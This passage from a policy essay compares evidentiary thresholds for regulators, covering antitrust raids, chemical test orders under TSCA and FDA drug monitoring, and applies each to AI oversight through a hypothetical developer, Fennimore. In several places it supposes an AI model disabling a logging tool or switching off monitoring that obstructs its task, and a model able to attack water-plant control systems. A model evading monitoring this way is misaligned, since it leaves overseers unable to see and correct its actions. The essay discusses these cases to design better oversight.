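The regulation behind the raid may soon change. The European Commission consulted on a revision between July and October 2025 and held a workshop that December, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and that member states would negotiate it in 2027. No proposal seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the 2003 rules still apply.

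### The British test

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may open an investigation under section 25 of the Competition Act 1998 when it has "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that a company has broken the ban on anticompetitive agreements or the ban on abusing a dominant position. Those grounds also allow it to compel documents and answers, and to visit business premises, normally after giving written notice. It generally needs a warrant to arrive unannounced and search. To get one, it must usually show a judge reasonable grounds for suspecting both that the documents are on the premises and that the company would hide or destroy them if asked to produce them.

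So the extra evidence needed for a British raid mostly concerns what the company would do with its files, not whether it broke the law. The same distinction makes sense for AI. If a developer's systems delete logs after thirty days, an authority might have a strong reason to arrive without warning, even with only modest evidence against the developer.

### American demands for information

The antitrust division of the US Justice Department has a lower threshold. It can issue a civil investigative demand when it has "reason to believe" that a person may have material or information relevant to a civil antitrust investigation. It can therefore send a demand to a company that it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing, such as a trucking firm that delivered a suspected cartel's cement. Congress created these demands in 1962 for companies under investigation and extended them to outsiders in 1976.

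The department must still be investigating a possible violation, and the demand has to describe the conduct and name the law that may apply. The appeals court found the FTC's demand to Media Matters vague on that point. For an AI authority, the power over outsiders could matter more than the power over the developer. If Fennimore rents its computers from a cloud company, that company may have its own record of what ran in March, which Fennimore's managers cannot delete.

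The FTC can go further under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it order companies to file special reports about their business. Section 6(b) was one of the powers at issue in *Morton Salt*, and the FTC uses it for studies that have no law enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about the big cloud companies' investments in AI developers, and in January 2025 its staff published a report on the answers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children. It did not need to accuse any of them of breaking the law, although it may open a case if the answers reveal a violation.

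A US agency has therefore already required frontier developers to answer questions about safety without any evidence against them. Section 6(b) has other limits. The agency has to write the questions, the companies may take months to answer, and the FTC's inquiry must concern business practices rather than, say, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under a paperwork rule, an agency also needs clearance from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more recipients. FTC studies often stop at nine companies for this reason, but that hardly matters when there are so few frontier developers.

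### Mergers: size first, concern second

Merger control requires companies to hand over information before anyone suspects a problem. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large deal must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days before closing it. The main cutoff was $126.4 million in 2025 and rises most years. The law does not presume that deals above it are harmful. Congress wanted the agencies to see these deals in advance because courts had found it very hard to separate two companies once they had combined their factories and staff.

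During the waiting period, the agencies' staff read the filing and sometimes call customers and competitors. If they are worried, one agency can issue a "second request", a demand for far more documents and data, and the companies usually cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have complied. The statute sets no evidentiary threshold for issuing one. In practice, the short deadline and the staff time needed to read the material limit second requests. According to the agencies' annual reports for the early 2020s, between about 1.5% and 3% of reported deals received one each year.

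At least 97 filers in 100 therefore hear little more, which makes the first filing easy to justify if it is short. In February 2025, a longer FTC form took effect that required written explanations of the deal and more internal documents. It roughly tripled the work of filing, and business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued. A federal court in Texas struck the new form down in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). The law lets the FTC ask for what is "necessary and appropriate" to judge whether a deal would break antitrust law, and the judge found that the FTC had not shown that the new form met this test.

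An appeals court declined on March 19, 2026 to suspend that ruling, and the old form came back immediately (Dierking and Kocse 2026). The FTC's appeal was still pending then, so the 2025 form could return. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* notes that the agencies can still ask companies for much of the same information, to be provided voluntarily in the first 30 days or in response to a second request.

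The Texas case shows that the government may have to justify an ex ante demand even though it needs no evidence against the companies that must comply. For a merger form, it may have to show that the extra pages help it find bad mergers often enough to be worth everyone's time. A regulator that designs routine reports for AI developers should expect the same challenge, and would do well to record which answers led to a second look.

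### When no rule covers the conduct

Reasonable suspicion, sufficiently serious indicia and the British test all require the authority to suspect a violation. This requirement is mostly workable in antitrust because the prohibitions are so broad. Article 101 dates from the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, and its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of quarterly calls with investors. But they banned "concerted practices" in general terms, which was enough for the Commission to suspect Michelin of one.

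Even so, requiring suspicion of an infringement misses some harmful conduct. Two petrol stations on the same road might match each other's price every morning without ever having spoken about it. Drivers may pay as much as they would under a cartel, but without an agreement there is ordinarily no violation, so an authority could prove all of this and still have no infringement to suspect. The CMA does not need to suspect one to refer a market for a full investigation, only to have reasonable grounds for suspecting that some feature of the market restricts competition. In 2020 the European Commission considered asking for a similar tool, which would have let it impose remedies without finding an infringement, but gave up the idea. It can study the petrol stations through a sector inquiry, but the inquiry doesn't allow it to impose remedies.

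AI laws are newer and narrower than Article 101, so the same problem arises more often with them. The engineer's email would probably still support reasonable suspicion, because one plausible reading points to an unreported incident. Under the *Michelin* test, that can be enough even if the email also has an innocent reading.

The engineer might instead write that Fennimore's newest model has learned, in the company's own tests, to break into the control software of water treatment plants, and attach two hundred pages of results. Fennimore has published its safety framework, complied with it fully and filed every report on time. The evidence is far better than in the first email, and the danger is far greater. But if no rule forbids having such a model, an authority that needs a suspected violation could not use compulsory powers, however strong the evidence of danger.

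## The "may present an unreasonable risk" test for chemicals

An industrial chemical, like Fennimore's water-plant model, can be dangerous even if its maker breaks no rule. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make even a law-abiding company test a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment".

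A test requirement usually costs a company more than a subpoena does, because the company must pay a laboratory to produce new data rather than hand over existing documents.

### Why the EPA ordered so few tests

In 1976 Congress declared that the companies that make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing data on the chemicals' effects. But it did not make them test an existing chemical until the EPA issued a regulation, called a test rule, that required it. To issue one, the EPA usually had to find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, that existing data were insufficient to judge its effects, and that testing was necessary to provide the missing data.

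The EPA needed some evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could order tests to determine whether it was. For a chemical that nobody had studied, there was often no such evidence, and its maker had little reason to look for any, since a worrying result could lead to a test rule or a ban. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for AI that concerns who the law covers but creates a similar obstacle for regulators.

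Stephenson's *Chemical Regulation* (2006) is testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It reported that in almost three decades the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) had found that the EPA received test results for only 22 chemicals in its first fifteen years under the law. The EPA had assessed 13 of them and concluded that three were dangerous. It picked chemicals it already had reason to worry about, so three in 13 is weak evidence about the rest of the market, but the result suggests that the tests were worth having.

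The count of 200 slightly overstates how little was known, because companies also tested some chemicals voluntarily and many of the 62,000 were barely used. The evidentiary threshold was also only part of the problem, since the process would have been slow under any threshold. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a test rule could take three to five years to finalize, and companies then needed another two to two and a half years for the tests.

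### The exposure route

Section 4 of TSCA, which covers testing, also lets the EPA issue a test rule without any sign that a chemical is toxic. The EPA must find that companies produce the chemical in substantial quantities, and that it is likely to enter the environment in substantial quantities or that many people may come into contact with it. As on the risk route, existing data must be insufficient and testing necessary. Widespread exposure to a chemical can therefore justify testing when its effects are unknown.

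The EPA used this approach with cumene, a liquid that manufacturers turn into phenol and acetone. The industry sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's estimate of how much cumene leaked into the air, rejected its finding about releases into water, and generally upheld the rule, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). The judges also wanted the EPA to explain what it meant by "substantial".

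In 1993 the EPA defined substantial production as at least one million pounds a year, and substantial human exposure as exposure of at least 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. Companies can use these thresholds to work out whether a test rule might be coming. The thresholds don't cover chemicals that are dangerous in small amounts, which the EPA has to pursue by finding that they may present an unreasonable risk.

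### A survey about gloves

The main decision on the risk route is the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (Wald 1988), which upheld a rule requiring tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that factories use to make metal soaps and other industrial products. Manufacturing uses up all the EHA, so consumers never encounter it. The EPA worried that EHA might get on the skin of the roughly 400 workers who handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year, and might damage their livers or harm a fetus. That was fewer workers than the threshold the EPA later set for the exposure route, so the agency needed evidence of toxicity.

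That evidence was poor. One study found more malformed fetuses among animals given EHA, but the EPA considered the study unsuitable for assessing human risk. Animals in the main studies received 10 to 30 times the dose a worker might get from a spill. EHA does resemble valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that can harm embryos. The industry's trade association argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

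The court disagreed, mostly because of the structure of the law. Section 6 lets the EPA regulate a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, while section 4 lets it require testing of a chemical that only "may present" one. If the EPA could already show that the risk was real, it could regulate the chemical without the test. A House committee had made this point in 1976, but had also ruled out tests based on "mere conjecture or speculation". The court therefore required a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that workers come into contact with the chemical and that it is toxic enough, at that level of contact, to present an unreasonable risk.

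This threshold resembles reasonable suspicion and is higher than the one in *Morton Salt*, which lets an agency demand reports out of official curiosity. Wald quoted an earlier ruling that the EPA could not require testing "based on little more than scientific curiosity". The higher threshold for testing seems reasonable because laboratory tests are expensive.

The industry also wanted the EPA to produce direct evidence that EHA got onto workers' skin, such as a witness or a measurement. The EPA could only infer exposure from other facts. About 100 processing plants used the chemical, and they probably did not all handle it the same way. Workers had to fill, empty and clean drums. No federal regulation required them to wear gloves, and EHA's mild smell would not keep anyone away from it.

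To rebut this, the trade association had hired a consultant to survey companies about gloves, but the results supported the EPA. A quarter of the companies reported occasional skin contact, a fifth did not monitor whether workers wore gloves, and 8% did not tell workers to wear them. The researchers had visited no plants and had told the companies that their answers would go into comments on the EPA's proposal, so the true figures may have been worse. The court held that the EPA could rely on inference as long as the probability of contact was more than theoretical in light of all the evidence, including the industry's. Even rare contact could be enough, because a single dose might harm a fetus.

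The EPA used a "see-saw" approach, in which strong evidence of toxicity could make up for thin evidence of exposure, as long as both were above a minimum. The court did not decide whether the law required this approach. It did require the EPA to identify the facts behind its suspicion, and it examined those facts more closely than judges examine most agency decisions.

The court upheld the rule because the threshold was low, but the process was still slow. A committee of government scientists flagged EHA in May 1984, and the companies submitted the last results in June 1988, four months before the court ruled.

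Fennimore's water-plant model would easily pass this test, since two hundred pages of the company's own results are much better evidence than a few flawed animal studies. The email about the logging tool would probably pass too, because a named witness's account of a particular event is more than a theory. It would not matter whether Fennimore had a duty to report the episode.

### Orders without a finding of risk

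Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016, partly because the EPA had been slow. The agency now has to sort existing chemicals into high and low priority, and it is supposed to finish evaluating each high-priority chemical within three years. When it needs new information for an evaluation, it can order tests without issuing a regulation and without finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It can also still use the older routes.

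The phrase "may present" is still part of the definition of a high-priority chemical, which the EPA uses when it sorts chemicals by priority. A lack of data used to keep the EPA from acting, but now, if the agency asks for more data and still cannot tell whether a chemical belongs on the low-priority list, it must give the chemical high priority.

The change was sharper for new chemicals. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making one. Under the old law, the company had to submit the data it had, but GAO pointed out in 2005 that it did not have to do any testing unless a test rule applied. If the EPA did not act in time, the company could begin production. Now the EPA must reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts. If the information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, the agency must issue an order that prohibits or restricts the chemical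 while the company develops more information. The order may allow production and only limit how the company uses the chemical or require workers to wear protective gear.

This arrangement causes delays. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for new and existing chemicals since 2016. When the agency is late, a company with a harmless new chemical has to wait, and so do customers who might have used it to replace something worse.

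### Quail and spreadsheets

Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024) reported the first court ruling on the new test orders, which came in July 2024. The EPA had ordered seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent on its high-priority list, on earthworms and birds. For the bird test, a laboratory would add the chemical to the feed of bobwhite quail and see how well they reproduced. The EPA estimated this would cost $288,283. The Vinyl Institute, a trade group representing the companies, argued that the agency first had to show that birds come into contact with potentially toxic amounts.

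In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument, though one of the three judges did not join this part of the opinion. The 1988 standard did not apply because it belongs to the old risk route. The EPA had to show only that it needed the information for its evaluation, and it had done so. Monitoring had found the chemical in soil and water where birds might encounter it, and the agency had found no data on how long-term exposure affects them.

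The court threw out the order anyway. Before requiring tests, the EPA must publish a statement of need that explains how it used existing information and why it has to use vertebrate animals, and substantial evidence must support the explanation. The agency had considered computer models that might have replaced the quail tests, but its analysis was in internal spreadsheets that the companies saw only after they sued. Its statement also failed to explain why data on mammals could not answer the question about birds. An EPA official later gave the court a good reason, that birds and mammals differ too much in anatomy and physiology, but the judges considered only what had been public when the EPA issued the order.

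Under the 2016 power, the EPA needs little evidence that a chemical is dangerous but a good deal of evidence that information is missing. A company can dispute that the information is missing by submitting existing studies instead of running the test. The EPA has withdrawn some test requirements after receiving studies that provided the information it needed.

### Attempts to raise the threshold in 2026

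The chemical industry would like a higher threshold for some of these decisions. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, compares two drafts that congressional committees released early in the year. The House draft would revise many parts of the law, including the EPA's testing powers, Manufacturing Dive reported. The Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals. Hill Heat criticized the Senate draft in its listing for the hearing, *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), warning that it would introduce a "more likely than not" threshold for regulating toxic risks. The trade association had asked for the same standard in the EHA case, but for testing.

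Neither draft has become law. A spending act signed on September 2 extended the EPA's power to collect fees that help pay for its reviews (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but would probably not change the substance of the law. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so the 2016 thresholds seem fairly unlikely to change for now.

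### What DuPont did not report

The EPA also depends on companies to report evidence of danger, because they are often the only ones who have it. Section 8(e) of TSCA requires a company to inform the agency immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk, unless the company knows the EPA already has that information.

Starting in 1951, the chemical maker DuPont used PFOA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, at a West Virginia plant for its Teflon products. According to an enforcement memo from EPA (2013), DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta, but did not send the data to the EPA. From 1987 on, DuPont also knew that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline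 allowed.

In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont directly for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, under a hazardous waste permit. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 data, and the EPA had no way to tell that the answer was incomplete. The agency learned of the data in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over drinking water near the plant, sent it documents he had obtained from the company in the lawsuit.

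DuPont argued that it had already submitted similar data from laboratory animals, so the human data merely confirmed them and did not establish a substantial risk. The EPA had no human data at the time and considered them highly significant. DuPont's argument still shows a weakness in any duty that depends on how alarming the evidence is. Evidence usually arrives bit by bit, and a company can nearly always find a reason why the latest bit doesn't change much.

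The maximum penalty for the placenta data alone, counted daily over nearly twenty years, was $183.8 million. But the EPA feared that a judge would divide the daily rate by thirty, count only the last five years, or both. It had also made its own rules less clear during the 1990s by running a program that encouraged companies to report old data late. The judge in the case reported "great difficulty making sense" of one of the program's documents. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (EPA 2005). The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e), and included the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times article *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*, which also reported that researchers had by then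 found PFOA in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested.

In 2019 Congress added a reporting duty for PFAS, section 8(a)(7), that leaves less to a company's judgment. Anyone who has manufactured or imported these chemicals for commercial purposes since 2011 must report on them, including any health data, whether or not the data look alarming. The EPA issued the rule in October 2023 (Bergeson 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule*) but has repeatedly postponed the deadline. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to prevent the latest delay (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Even a reporting duty with no evidentiary threshold produces no information until the agency decides to collect the reports.

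### Exposure and missing information as triggers for AI

TSCA's exposure route suggests that a regulator could require tests of an AI model because many people are exposed to it, even with no sign that it is dangerous. A scope threshold based on training compute instead measures the size of the effort to develop the model.

Measuring exposure by the number of users would miss the risk from internal deployment. The EPA could count workers exposed to EHA because the chemical could only harm people who came into contact with it. But even if only forty engineers used Fennimore's newest model, it could still reach outsiders through the internet or through code that the company ships. A better measure for such models might be the systems they can change, the passwords they hold, and how much of their work nobody reviews. The authority could also infer much of the exposure. If Fennimore told it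 that a fifth of its teams never looked at the model's logs, the authority would not have to catch the model misbehaving in one of those teams.

The 2016 reform suggests that missing information can also be a trigger, but this is harder to apply to AI. Chemists have standard tests for effects on birds, worms and livers, so the EPA can identify which results it lacks for a solvent. AI evaluators have no agreed list of tests, and a new model may have abilities that nobody has designed a test for. Information about a frontier model is therefore always insufficient in some respect, so an authority that could order tests on that basis could order them at any time and would effectively have no threshold.

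The statement of need could partly supply the missing limit. The authority would have to name a specific question, such as whether Fennimore's model switches off monitoring that gets in the way of a task, and explain why existing tests do not answer it. If Fennimore had already run tests on that question, it could respond with the results within days. Otherwise, the authority would learn that it had not run them.

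A public statement of what is unknown about a model's ability to attack water plants might attract people who want to use the model for that. But the D.C. Circuit would not let the EPA rely on reasons it had kept out of the public record, so an AI statute would probably have to expressly allow a confidential version of the statement. It would probably also have to require the authority to give that version to the developer with the order.

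## Safety signals and the burden of proof in drug regulation

Before 2016, the EPA could generally order tests on a chemical only after finding some evidence against it. A drug company, by contrast, must test a medicine and show that it is safe before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then monitors the medicine on the market and needs much less evidence to start asking questions than to end sales.

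Congress built part of this system after the thalidomide disaster. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object by a deadline. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that thalidomide hurt anyone, but kept replying that the safety data were inadequate. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. That October Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs work.

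### Permission to start a trial

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already running.

Under 21 CFR 312.42, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* summarizes, the FDA may put a trial on hold if the trial would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the company's application does not contain enough information to assess the risk. The agency can therefore stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. An older FDA handbook, *Clinical Hold Decision*, describes a hold as the response when the agency "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a trial avoids unreasonable risk.

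The FDA can also put a trial on hold because of how the company plans to run it. One of its examples is a plan to give every volunteer, at the same time, a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. In a 2006 London trial that British regulators had allowed, researchers gave the experimental antibody TGN1412 to six healthy men within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. The FDA may also put a larger, later trial on hold if its design clearly cannot answer the question being studied, since patients would then take a risk for nothing.

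Before ordering a hold, FDA staff usually try to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. The FDA can order a hold by telephone, but it must explain the reasons in writing within 30 days and identify the information behind its decision. When the company sends a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to decide whether the trial may proceed.

An AI authority with this power could tell Fennimore to keep most of its staff away from its water-plant model until the company explained how it would contain it. As with test orders, the authority would have to name the missing facts.

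### Approval

After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug. Under section 355 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe "or do not show that such drug is safe". A drug with ambiguous results therefore fails. The FDA must also refuse if the company has not tested safety by "all methods reasonably applicable", or if there is too little information to decide. Since nearly every medicine harms someone, in practice the agency asks whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it.

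The company also needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from adequate and well-controlled trials. For decades the FDA usually expected two such trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one with confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or results from a similar drug. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would now be the norm. That June, the agency issued revised draft guidance to match, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former officials had raised concerns about how the FDA developed and announced the policy.

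The change is about effectiveness but may also affect safety, because a company that runs fewer large trials will often have tested its drug on fewer people.

### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none develops liver failure. The drug could still cause it. If the true risk is *p* per patient, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

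For 3,000 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could develop liver failure without contradicting the trial results. With 1,500 patients, the limit doubles to 1 in 500, or 2,000 cases per million users. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 patients with no cases.

The limit is a maximum, and the true number could be zero. But the calculation assumes that the trial patients resemble the people who will use the drug. Trials often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and many last only months, too short to reveal a harm that takes two years to appear. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of an AI system that millions of people use.

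The rule of three does not help with a harm that is already common. Older people have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, so researchers have to compare the rate among those who took it with the rate in a similar group who did not.

### Reports of harm after approval

Because trials miss rare harms, drug companies must report harms that patients suffer after approval. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives companies 15 calendar days to report any harm that is both serious and unexpected. Serious harms include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A harm is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it. Companies must report other harms every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year.

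The company generally has to report an event "whether or not considered drug related", which leaves it much less room for argument than DuPont had under TSCA's reporting duty. In return, the regulation provides that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. Events in post-approval studies are an exception and need a 15-day report only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them.

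These rules work fairly well for injuries but less well for near misses. An event does not count as life-threatening merely because a more severe version might have killed the patient. An AI rule that copied this definition would probably miss the episode at Fennimore, because a disabled logging tool does not injure anyone.

### Turning reports into signals

A safety signal is a concern that a product is causing more harm than expected. The U.S. Code defines a narrower term, "signal of a serious risk", as information from a trial, adverse event reports, published research or similar data that relates to a serious harm associated with a drug. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, so a signal can rest on very little evidence.

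The FDA still needs some way of finding signals, because it handles far too many reports to consider each one closely. When the FDA launched a single database in March 2026, it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate ones, covering all of its products from medicines to pet food. One common way to screen drug reports is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the same share for all other drugs. An invented example shows how it works:

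| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about drug X and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 4. Under the usual cutoffs, which three British researchers proposed in 2001, a possible link between a drug and a harm deserves a closer look if there are at least three reports of it, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, is about 44 here, well above the cutoff, so the possible link between drug X and liver failure deserves a closer look.

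A ratio of 4 does not mean that drug X makes liver failure four times as likely, because nobody has counted how many people took the drug. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If another 1,000 patients on drug X reported nausea, the ratio would fall to 2, although the number of liver failure reports had not changed. The FDA mostly uses a related method that adjusts for small numbers, but it has the same basic weakness.

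Every quarter the FDA publishes a list of potential safety signals it is evaluating. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* emphasizes that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency has concluded that the drug has the listed risk. After evaluating a signal, the FDA may take no action, change the label, ask for more data or, rarely, take the drug off the market.

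### Ordering a study after approval

Since March 25, 2008, the FDA has been able to order a company to study a drug that is already approved, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. It can require a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected risk when "available data indicates the potential for a serious risk". The third ground is close to TSCA's "may present" test. As with the chemical EHA, the evidence can come from a related substance.

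For a drug already on the market, the FDA also needs new safety information, though a new analysis of old data counts.

The law then limits which kind of research the agency may demand. It distinguishes clinical trials from studies, meaning any research in which the investigators do not decide which people get the drug, such as an analysis of medical records or an experiment on animals. The agency may not order a study unless it determines that reports of harm and its own monitoring system "will not be sufficient", and it may not order a clinical trial unless a study would be insufficient. Article 92 of the EU AI Act sets a similar order for compliance checks.

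FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guidance, explains how the agency decides whether to order a study of a drug already on the market. Reports of harm may be enough to assess a reaction that is rare, appears soon after the patient starts the drug and seldom has another cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. The monitoring system, which searches insurance and medical records, may be enough if those records reliably show who took the drug and who was harmed, and if they follow enough patients for long enough. Neither source can show whether a drug causes cancer in animals, so the FDA can order a study of that question without trying either first.

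### Withdrawal

The FDA may withdraw approval if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe. Under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, it may also do so if the new evidence, together with the old, reveals that the drug is "not shown to be safe". The agency needs new evidence to reconsider an approval, but it can then withdraw that approval for lack of convincing evidence of safety. The company has a right to a hearing, which can take years, so the FDA may instead ask it to withdraw the drug voluntarily.

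The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and may not delegate that decision. A secretary has used the power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, went through nearly all of these stages. It treated arthritis and was supposed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs such as naproxen. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after trials in roughly 5,400 patients. By then researchers working with Merck had found that the drug reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent blood clots. An FDA reviewer noted that it would take a larger group of patients to determine whether the drug raised the risk of heart problems.

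The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial in which about 4,000 patients took rofecoxib and about 4,000 took naproxen for around nine months. Merck learned the results in March 2000 and sent them to the FDA in June. The rofecoxib group had half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 heart attacks compared with 4 in the naproxen group. The article on the trial, published that November, reported 17 and 4. The journal's editors later criticized the article's authors for leaving out three heart attacks, and the authors responded that these had happened after the planned cutoff date.

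Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that rofecoxib had not harmed them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial recorded only 24 heart attacks, however, so the true difference could have been much smaller.

The FDA could not order another trial because it did not gain that power until 2008, and it had to negotiate the wording of the label with Merck. A warning about heart risks appeared in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. Under the current procedure, a company has 30 days to propose a new label or object, and talks normally last up to 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to order the change, and the company has 15 days to comply. The process takes about three months if nobody extends the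 talks or appeals.

A second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo, mainly to test whether it prevented colon polyps from returning. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, against 26 of 1,299 on the placebo, or 1.50 events per 100 patients per year against 0.78. Naproxen could not explain the difference this time. Merck took the drug off the market on September 30, 2004, when about 2 million people were using it. If all of them had faced the extra risk measured in APPROVe, there would have been around 14,000 extra events a year.

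| Threshold under today's rules | When the evidence met it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | May 1999 | Trials in about 5,400 patients |
| Potential for a serious risk, enough to order a study | By May 1999 | Lower prostacyclin |
| Signal of a serious risk | March 2000 | VIGOR: 20 heart attacks against 4 |
| Withdrawal, "not shown to be safe" | Arguably June 2000; more clearly September 2004 | VIGOR, then APPROVe |
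| Withdrawal, shown to be unsafe | September 2004 at the earliest | APPROVe |

Even the last date is open to dispute. In February 2005 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug's benefits still justified selling it, though Merck never brought it back.

So the evidence justified a study about five years before the drug left the market, and VIGOR gave a clear signal four and a half years before. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks measured in trials to everyone with a prescription, but even a tenth of it would be roughly 9,000 to 14,000 cases. A power to order a trial in 2000 would have shortened the delay but not removed it, since APPROVe took more than four years, though a trial of patients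 with a higher risk of heart disease could have been quicker.

Reports from doctors would probably not have settled the question either, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack will rarely suspect the arthritis pills.

### Objections to the system

The oldest complaint is that most harms never reach the FDA. Doctors are busy, and only manufacturers and a few others have to report. A 2006 review of 37 studies found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported. The reports therefore cannot be used to estimate how common a harm is, but they can still help detect one. If doctors report one in ten harms for every drug, the proportional reporting ratio is the same as if they reported them all. The ratio becomes misleading when reporting is uneven, for example after a newspaper story about one drug. The FDA therefore has good reason to search medical records as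 well, because those data do not depend on anyone suspecting a drug.

Signals can also be false. Screening a thousand drugs for a thousand harms means checking a million pairs, and if chance alone pushes one pair in a thousand over the cutoffs, the screen will produce a thousand false signals. False signals matter because patients may stop taking a drug that helps them. In 2007 an analysis of past trials suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA restricted it in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the danger. By then few doctors still prescribed it. The public doesn't always recognize that a signal only obliges the FDA to look, which is the usual defense of tolerating false signals.

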